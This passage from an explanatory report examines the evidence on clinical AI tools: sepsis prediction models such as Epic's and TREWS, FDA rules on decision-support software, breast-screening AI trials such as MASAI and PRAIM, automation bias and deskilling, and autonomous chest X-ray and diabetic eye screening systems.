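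Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after each had switched to the new version of the model. The old version kept running in the background without sending alerts, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

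| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on these patients, and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In the cases it caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the site. The criticism that the software only reflects what doctors already suspect therefore applies much less to this version.

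False alarms remain common, and better modelling can only partly reduce them, because positive predictive value falls as a condition becomes rarer. MetroHealth had the best specificity of the four, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one at Oregon, because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of MetroHealth's encounters and 6.4% of Oregon's. Even a 4% false-alarm rate produces many false alerts when almost all patients are free of the disease.

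The figures in the last column are calculated differently from the eight alerts per case at Michigan in 2021. Every score above the threshold is a separate alert, and an alert is correct only if the patient becomes septic within 12 hours. If each patient is counted once over the whole stay, the range falls to between four and eight alerts per case. The lower figures are relevant to a hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watch list, and the higher ones to a hospital that expects a nurse to respond to every alert. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

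The 60% also leaves out patients who became septic in their first hour and had no blood count available, because the model gives no reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis there before it met the formal definition. Some of the excluded patients were no doubt so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without the software.

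Another problem is that the researchers used a standard definition of sepsis that requires staff to have ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so the data leave out cases that everyone overlooked. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that then classify the patient as septic, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that this second effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both models without showing staff the alerts, but they could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital may therefore find it hard to switch off an advisory tool, even though its clinicians can overrule it.

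The study measured prediction but not whether patients did better, which is typical of the field. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning software for sepsis, only three of which examined the software's effects on care or on patients.

### TREWS and the speed of the response

One of the three studies concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published its results from five hospitals in and around Baltimore and Washington. TREWS prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert and to confirm or dismiss it in the patient's record. Unlike most alert systems, it therefore measures how quickly somebody responded.

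TREWS monitored 590,736 patients between April 2018 and September 2020. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, and divided them by how quickly clinicians responded. Clinicians confirmed about 4,200 of the alerts within three hours and nearly 2,700 later, according to Science & Enterprise.

After adjustment for how ill the patients were and how they presented, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative difference was 18.7%, which implies mortality of around 18% in the late group and 14% in the prompt group. Among patients the system had marked as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Patients in the prompt group also received antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours earlier. If the prompt response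 caused the whole difference in mortality, it prevented one death for every 30 patients.

Healthcare in Europe's *Early detection of sepsis with the help of AI* describes this as the system reducing sepsis mortality by nearly 20%. The study does not support that claim, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The researchers compared a fast response to the alert with a slow one, which does not show how these patients would have fared without TREWS.

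The comparison also doesn't prove that responding quickly saved lives, because nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or a slow response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* suggests that a patient whose alert waited for more than three hours may have had a small or overstretched care team, which would give worse care with or without the software. Doctors may also confirm textbook cases quickly and hesitate over confusing ones, which are harder to treat. Adjusting for severity can correct only for differences that appear in the patient record, which mostly omits staffing levels and doctors' uncertainty.

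The size of the effect is somewhat suspicious. If mortality rises by 4% for each hour of delay, shortening the delay by 1.85 hours should lower it by about 7%, well short of 18.7%. Prompt confirmation may have brought other benefits, such as closer monitoring, and the 4% is an uncertain estimate from observational research. But some of the remaining difference probably reflects differences between the patients who got a quick response and those who didn't. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

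Better evidence on speed comes from a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, which randomised groups instead of individuals. According to the 2025 review, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with machine-learning alerts received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. So an alert can make treatment faster, at least in the one hospital that ran the trial. This makes a benefit from TREWS more believable, though the trial tested different software.

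### Accuracy, volume and response

An alert helps a patient only if the model flags her, the flag comes before the staff have noticed the problem, and someone then acts in time. The benefit depends on the product of the probabilities of these three events, so it is small if any one of them is unlikely.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If Michigan's staff had responded at that rate in 2019, regardless of which patients were really ill, they would have followed up about 109 of the 842 sepsis stays the model flagged, or 4% of all 2,552 cases. Real clinicians would do better, because they can often tell which alerts are plausible. But they would have to check eight flagged patients to find each case of sepsis, so ignoring most alerts is also a sensible way for a busy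 nurse to save time.

People who see many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, an effect called *alert fatigue*. They treat true alarms the same way because both kinds look identical on the screen. Alert fatigue is roughly the reverse of automation bias, but both can occur on the same ward. A nurse may dismiss alerts out of habit and still assume that a patient without an alert is fine.

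The number of alerts therefore affects safety separately from accuracy. Lowering the alert threshold raises measured sensitivity, but fewer patients may get help if the extra alarms make staff ignore the rest. A test on stored records cannot detect this effect because staff never received the alerts. Hospitals can interrupt staff only for the patients at highest risk, or have a nurse screen alerts before they reach a doctor, although screening also takes the nurse's time.

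The design of the response may explain part of the contrast between the Epic model and TREWS. The same commentary attributes the better results of TREWS largely to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it around their work. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study based on interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS, reports that one of the hospitals previously had a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two general criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Working with clinicians probably helps, but the Epic model and TREWS also differ in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support they had from their hospitals. The commentary acknowledges this, but it overstates the evidence by calling the TREWS study a trial that showed reduced mortality.

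A sepsis alert has an extra point of failure compared with an autonomous system, because a clinician must see the alert and act on it. She can reject a false alarm, which spares the patient unnecessary antibiotics, but she can also reject a true one. If nobody sees the alert, it does not help the patient.

### When decision support counts as a medical device

The FDA's authority over such software depends on whether it is a medical device. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out the four criteria in the Act. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all of them:

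1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
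4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A sepsis model that uses laboratory results and occasional temperature readings could meet both. But the FDA regards hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, so a model that analysed those would fail the first criterion.

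The fourth criterion comes closest to a legal definition of advice. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by telling users what the software is for, which data it uses, how it was built and tested, and what is unusual or missing in the current case. The explanation should be in plain language even if the algorithm is complex or secret. In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its training data or the factors behind each recommendation. This is so even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and doctors have time to consider its suggestions.

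A sepsis alert could disclose all of this and still fail, because a doctor who has to act immediately can make little use of a list of 12 contributing factors. The FDA holds that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation.

In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA had applied the same reasoning to the third criterion. It argued, in text reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they are short of time or when the software offers a single answer instead of several options. The agency concluded that software for time-critical decisions and software that gives a single answer both direct clinicians' judgement instead of supporting it. It also counted a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, so a sepsis model could fail the criterion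 without sending any alert. MedTech Dive called this the biggest policy change in the guidance because it settled the unclear status of predictive tools, and noted that hospitals were already using several of them.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The main changes concern the third criterion:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
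|---|---|---|
| Time-critical use | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | May benefit from the same leniency, for example a score for future heart disease, but not for a heart attack in the next 24 hours |
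| Sepsis alert | Device | Device |

FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that software that analyses medical information to detect sepsis and alert a clinician remains a device. They said this is because it produces a specific diagnostic output and a time-critical alarm.

The revision affects slower decisions more. Software that recommends a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history can now avoid enforcement if no other choice is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review its reasoning. The FDA also dropped the passage about single answers encouraging over-reliance, but kept the one about lack of time. The lumberjack effect is a reason to regret that removal, because the danger it describes begins when software selects the decision, whether or not anyone is in a hurry.

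### Too strict or too loose?

Lawyers for manufacturers called the 2022 version an overreach. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) argued that the FDA had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute. Opponents also formally petitioned against the guidance. The FDA rejected the petition in January 2025, and National Law Review finds it ironic that a year later the agency loosened some of the positions it had just defended.

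The textual argument has merit because the third criterion covers software that supports or provides recommendations, and Congress did not limit it to non-urgent decisions or to lists of several options. Time fits better under the fourth criterion because clinicians need time to review a recommendation independently. The FDA dropped the time test from the third criterion, which was the weaker half of its argument, but kept it under the fourth and reached the same result for sepsis.

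Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says they do not fundamentally deregulate the software. Cooley and Covington are right about sepsis alerts, while McDermott's description fits software that gives a single recommendation in routine care.

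Others think that oversight has always been too weak. In Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Singh called for more regulation of clinical software. He also wanted more open-source models, which hospitals could easily test and turn off if they proved useless. The Michigan results support his case for testing, because hundreds of hospitals had adopted a model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the hospital he studied.

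Regulating sepsis software as a device would solve only part of that problem. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and the four criteria determine which software the agency oversees but set no accuracy standard. Even a rigorous review before sale could not establish how a model will perform in a given hospital. In the 2026 study, the threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without testing it on its own patients' data could miss many sepsis cases.

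## Breast-screening AI as second reader, sorter and sole reader

A sepsis model only sends alerts that somebody has to answer. Software that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) can be used in several ways with the same score. Some of these uses add a check to the radiologists' work, and others remove one.

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree or are unsure, a consensus meeting decides whether to *recall* the woman (invite her back for more tests). Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. This small gain requires a thousand extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

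### One score, four roles

Producing a cancer score is information analysis, like producing a sepsis score. How far the later stages are automated depends on how the screening programme uses the score. The levels below are approximate positions on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation.

| Role | What happens | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking lesions | The software highlights suspicious spots, and the radiologist decides what they are | Decision selection | 4 |
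| Sorting | The score determines whether one or two radiologists read the scan | Decision selection, but about the reading and not about cancer | 7 |
| Replacing a reader | The software and one radiologist each assess the scan, and a consensus meeting considers any scan that either flags | Decision selection | 4 |
| Sole reading | The software reports the scan as normal and no human looks at it | Decision selection and action implementation | 7 or higher |

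Marking counts as decision selection here, as it did for Lyell and colleagues. Sorting has a high level of automation because nobody approves the software's choice, but a radiologist still reads every scan. Software that replaces one of the two readers has a low level of automation only for the scans it flags. If neither the software nor the radiologist finds anything suspicious, the woman gets a clear result after one person has read her scan instead of two.

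### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI both to mark and to sort mammograms. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 172 women opted out, so the participants closely resembled the women who normally attend screening.

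After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. The women and radiographers did not know which group an examination was in, but the radiologists did. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. On scans scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to display the marks only after reading the scan themselves. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

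Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 80,000 women, about half of whom were in the AI group:

| Score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Detected cancers are therefore heavily concentrated among the exams with high scores. The score is less informative about cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, which are found only later.

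The full trial gave these results, with the last three rows from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
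| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers than double reading (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false positives. It also needed about 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women. Double reading took 109,692 readings for 52,872 women, or 2,075 per 1,000. Hernström and colleagues' figures for the AI group, 61,248 readings for 53,043 women, work out at 1,155 per 1,000.

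The 1,155 readings are one for each woman, about 72 second readings of scans with a score of 10, about 76 at consensus meetings and a few extra for scans that the software could not score. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, so 920 readings would take about 18 hours. The trial did not measure the time actually saved, which would be less if radiologists spend longer on scans with marks.

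The design deliberately used automation bias. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they saw a low score and to look harder when they saw a high one. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra flag, despite the instruction, and false positives did not rise noticeably. This is good evidence against widespread commission errors. Omission errors are harder to rule out, because missed tumours go unnoticed until the women fall ill.

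### Cancers found between screenings

Because of those missed tumours, the trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if it led to at most 20% more of them. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, because the upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20.

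ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction. The counts were 82 and 93, a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women, and a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Gommers and colleagues themselves note that the trial was too small to show superiority. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but the researchers offered these comparisons only as description.

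The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of cancers, yet the AI group's total is 65 higher. Many of the extra cancers probably have counterparts in the control group that the next screening will find. Others may be *overdiagnosed*, meaning they would never have troubled the woman, and finding these raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

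Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Overdiagnosis is more likely with in situ cancers, especially low-grade ones, but the trial found no increase in the lowest grade. The next round of screening should show how many of the extra cancers were found earlier than they otherwise would have been.

The trial's evidence is thus limited to experienced Swedish radiologists using one AI program and one make of mammography machine, who did at least as well with about half the readings. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. MASAI did not test removing the second reader in screening programmes with less experienced radiologists.

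### PRAIM and its self-selected readers

The German PRAIM study is about four times as large as MASAI, but its evidence is weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI. A scan counted towards the AI group if at least one of the two used that viewer.

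The viewer, from the German company Vara, tagged more than half of all scans as normal. It also had a "safety net", a warning that appeared only when a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The warning marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could change her mind. This order protects her first reading from the software's influence, so the design works against automation bias, which MASAI tried to exploit. Radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only longer follow-up will show how many of the rejected warnings were also cancers.

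After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 in the control group. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read the scans with that tag in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom and made consensus meetings easier. The AI group therefore received too many easy scans. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis to give most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

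The result depends heavily on this correction. Before adjustment, the AI group had only about 8% more cancers detected per 1,000 women (6.4 against 6.0) and a higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). The adjustment is reasonable, and the result held up in several alternative analyses. But, as with TREWS, the adjustment can correct only for what the researchers recorded, a limit that MASAI's random assignment avoids. Two of the researchers worked for Vara. PRAIM is best read as a sign that MASAI's gain in detection is not limited to Sweden.

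### Replacing one of two readers

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* offers a case for letting software stand in for a radiologist. It used a Norwegian sample of 13,896 examinations, to which researchers had added extra cancer cases. They set the software's threshold so that its specificity matched that of the first radiologist. The software's sensitivity was then 68.3%, compared with 68.6% for the radiologist.

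ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, tested AI as a second reader on 55,581 women. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result. Scans that the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The researchers could therefore work out what any combination of readers would have found in the same women. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women.

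AI alone also performed about as well as double reading, as AuntMinnie reported in 2023. "Alone" is a little misleading, because radiologists at the consensus meeting still decided whether to recall the women whom the software had flagged. The software would have acted alone only when clearing scans, and no woman in the study depended on it for that, since two radiologists had also read her scan.

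### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

None of these studies gave radiologists wrong advice on purpose, so they can't show how often a radiologist would have been right without it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment that included wrong advice on purpose. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly from an AI system.

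The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
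| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists graded mammograms almost equally well whatever their experience when the AI's suggestions were correct, but even the very experienced graded fewer than half correctly when the AI was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high, which in practice could lead to a needless biopsy.

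The drop is alarming, but it does not translate directly into missed cancers, because a radiologist who gives a neighbouring grade counts as wrong here even if the woman's care would stay the same. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to grade, the software did not cause all of the drop. Clinics would also soon stop using a system that was wrong on 30% of scans.

The experiment also tests only half of the lumberjack prediction. Every radiologist received a recommended grade, so there was no comparison group that received a score or measurement instead. The experiment shows that wrong advice can do serious damage, but not that a wrong recommendation does more damage than a wrong score or measurement.

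The effect has the same direction in newer studies but varies in size. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and did not change among very experienced readers. This last result contrasts with Dratsch's result for experts, but each group contributed only 30 readings per condition.

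Unlike the mammography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025) had a baseline, because participants interpreted each X-ray before and after seeing the AI result. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points. On these figures, AI feedback would improve overall accuracy even if it were wrong fairly often, and experience would reduce but not eliminate the loss of accuracy from wrong feedback.

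In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, some radiologists in training said they had regraded a mammogram because the software pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the software. A record of final grades would not show this change in confidence, even if a doctor had become surer of a wrong grade.

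### Do doctors lose skill?

These experiments measure what happens while the software is on, so they would miss any loss of skill that shows up when it is off. The best-known evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done in the three months after.

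The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suspect that the doctors had grown used to the software's prompts and searched less attentively without them.

Other changes could have produced the same fall. The study was observational, and the patients before and after were different. The number of colonoscopies at the centres also rose, from 795 before to 1,382 after, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Detection with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it. Skill loss partly offset by the software would explain this pattern, but so would a busier clinic or patients with fewer adenomas. Three months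 is a short time for doctors with that much practice to lose a skill, but it is long enough to change a habit, and a lapse of attention may be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

MASAI provides indirect evidence against skill loss. Because the same radiologists read for both groups, any decline in their unaided reading would have lowered the control group's detection rate and made AI look better than it was. The control group's rate over the 20 months was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as in the screening programme before the trial. This does not rule out skill loss, because these radiologists kept practising without AI throughout, which they would not do in a programme that used AI for every scan.

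### Scans that no human reads

When no human reads a case, automation bias and skill loss cannot affect the reading, but no one can correct the software either. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray by itself when it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist, so it never diagnoses a disease alone. A CE mark received in 2022 allows Oxipit to sell it in Europe for autonomous use as a class IIb medical device, the second-highest of four risk classes.

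In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The software wrongly cleared 10 of the abnormal X-rays, including one of the 617 with critical findings. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, compared with about 72% for the radiologists' original reports, though radiologists may leave out minor or long-known findings that a research panel counts.

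That safety comes from clearing few X-rays. The software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would have spared radiologists about 8% of all the X-rays. The miss rate is also less reassuring for patients whose X-rays it would have reported as normal, because 10 of those 130 X-rays, or one in 13, were abnormal. That proportion should be much lower in general practice, where most chest X-rays are normal. A hospital would need to know its mix of patients before relying on the certificate.

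In breast screening, sole reading by software would save radiologists much more work. If software had cleared scans with scores of 1 to 7 among MASAI's first 80,000 women, it would have removed about two-thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group and missed 6 of the 244 cancers found there. In the Norwegian sample, it would have missed a similar share, 26 of 949. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the scans tagged as normal, screening in the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, and recalls would have fallen by 15%.

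But all three calculations count only cancers that a radiologist found, and radiologists may look less carefully at scans tagged as normal. PRAIM offers weak evidence of this. Among scans tagged as normal, readers found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans in the AI group, or one in 7,700, and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, or one in 4,300. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so the difference may be due to chance or selection. Omission errors would also produce this pattern. If they explain the difference, the rate of cancers missed by leaving these scans unread would be closer to the control group's figure.

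Newer software may agree more with radiologists without detecting more of the cancers they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, the share stayed at about 45%.

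MASAI, PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD all had at least one radiologist read every scan, so none tested AI as the sole reader for women whose care depended on it. When the final MASAI results came out in January 2026, Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals, because the method still requires at least one radiologist. Lång and colleagues had earlier cited unresolved legal and ethical questions about using software as the only reader.

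Among MASAI's first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 440 after a single reading, 114 of them because the woman had reported a symptom such as a lump. Software that receives only the image would not have this information, however accurate its score, so a programme in which radiologists stopped reading low-risk scans would need another way to make sure that somebody follows up reported symptoms.

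## Diabetic eye screening without a clinician reading the image

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, has worked in primary care without a human reader since 2018. It analyses photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes and decides who should see a specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision to it each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

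### From photograph to referral

Suppose a 58-year-old man with diabetes and no eye trouble visits his family doctor. A staff member uses a Topcon NW400 camera to take two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. This takes little training; the operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before and took a single four-hour course.

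The pictures go to the company's server, where the software first checks their quality. If they show the wrong part of the retina, are out of focus, or are badly exposed, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times. In the trial, 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 76% needed no drops.

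Separate detectors then search the pictures for signs of the disease, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another algorithm combines their findings into one result for the patient. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, if the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the doctor should refer the patient to an eye care professional. If the result is negative, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months. If the photographs never pass the quality check, the software gives no result, and the patient should still see an eye specialist, because a cataract or serious retinopathy may be why the photographs failed.

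| Stage | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Staff take the photographs, and the software accepts or rejects them |
| Information analysis | The software finds signs of disease |
| Decision selection | The software chooses between referral and another test in a year |
| Action implementation | Staff arrange the referral, and a specialist examines the patient and treats him if necessary |

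Staff must arrange a referral after a positive result, so that result is at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A negative result takes effect even if staff do nothing, because the patient goes home. The doctor may overrule either result, but has little basis for doing so if she cannot interpret a photograph of a retina. It therefore makes sense to call the output an autonomous decision, as Lyell and colleagues did, even though a doctor receives it.

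### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of retinopathy. IDx, which developed the software, paid for the trial. An outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from seeing the results until the end.

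After the practice's own staff had finished, a certified photographer took stereoscopic photographs of every participant, covering more than twice as much of the retina than the staff's images had, and an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs on a standard severity scale, and the majority grade counted. "More than mild" meant level 35 or above on that scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye.

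| Measure | Patients | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Images the software could analyse | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The first two estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. For specificity, the model corrects for the deliberate recruitment of people at higher risk.

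The software's estimated sensitivity exceeded 85%, which Abràmoff and colleagues describe as the target, but the confidence interval extends well below 85%. The formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, and the software passed easily. Another 40 participants had no complete reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above 75%.

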